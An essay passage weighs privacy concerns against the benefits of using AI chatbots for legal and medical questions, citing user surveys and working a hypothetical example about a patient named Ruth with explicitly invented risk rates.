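About half of American adults never use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues report that most of them give privacy as one of their reasons, though more cite lack of interest as a major reason. Some are probably missing help they would have wanted. In Zufferey and colleagues' survey, most users of hosted chatbots would not turn to one first for legal advice. This matters little if they can call a lawyer, but someone who can't afford one may sign a settlement without understanding it.

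Holding back details can also make an answer worse. Participants in Malki and colleagues' survey found it hard to balance privacy against usefulness. If Ruth asks how to prepare for her scan but doesn't mention that she takes metformin, she may get a sensible answer that omits an instruction she needed.

Suppose an assistant prompts one in 500 users each year to seek medical care they need, and misuses the data of one in 10,000. At these invented rates, a user who gives up the assistant is 20 times as likely to lose that benefit as to avoid that harm. If the two were equally serious, users would be better off keeping the assistant.

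Few people face such a stark choice, because they can often get the benefit with much less access than the assistant asks for. Ruth can ask about metformin and her type of scan in a chat with no connected accounts, leaving out her name and her depression, and then confirm the answer with the clinic. The provider may still link the question to her account, but it learns about one drug and one scan instead of her whole medical history.
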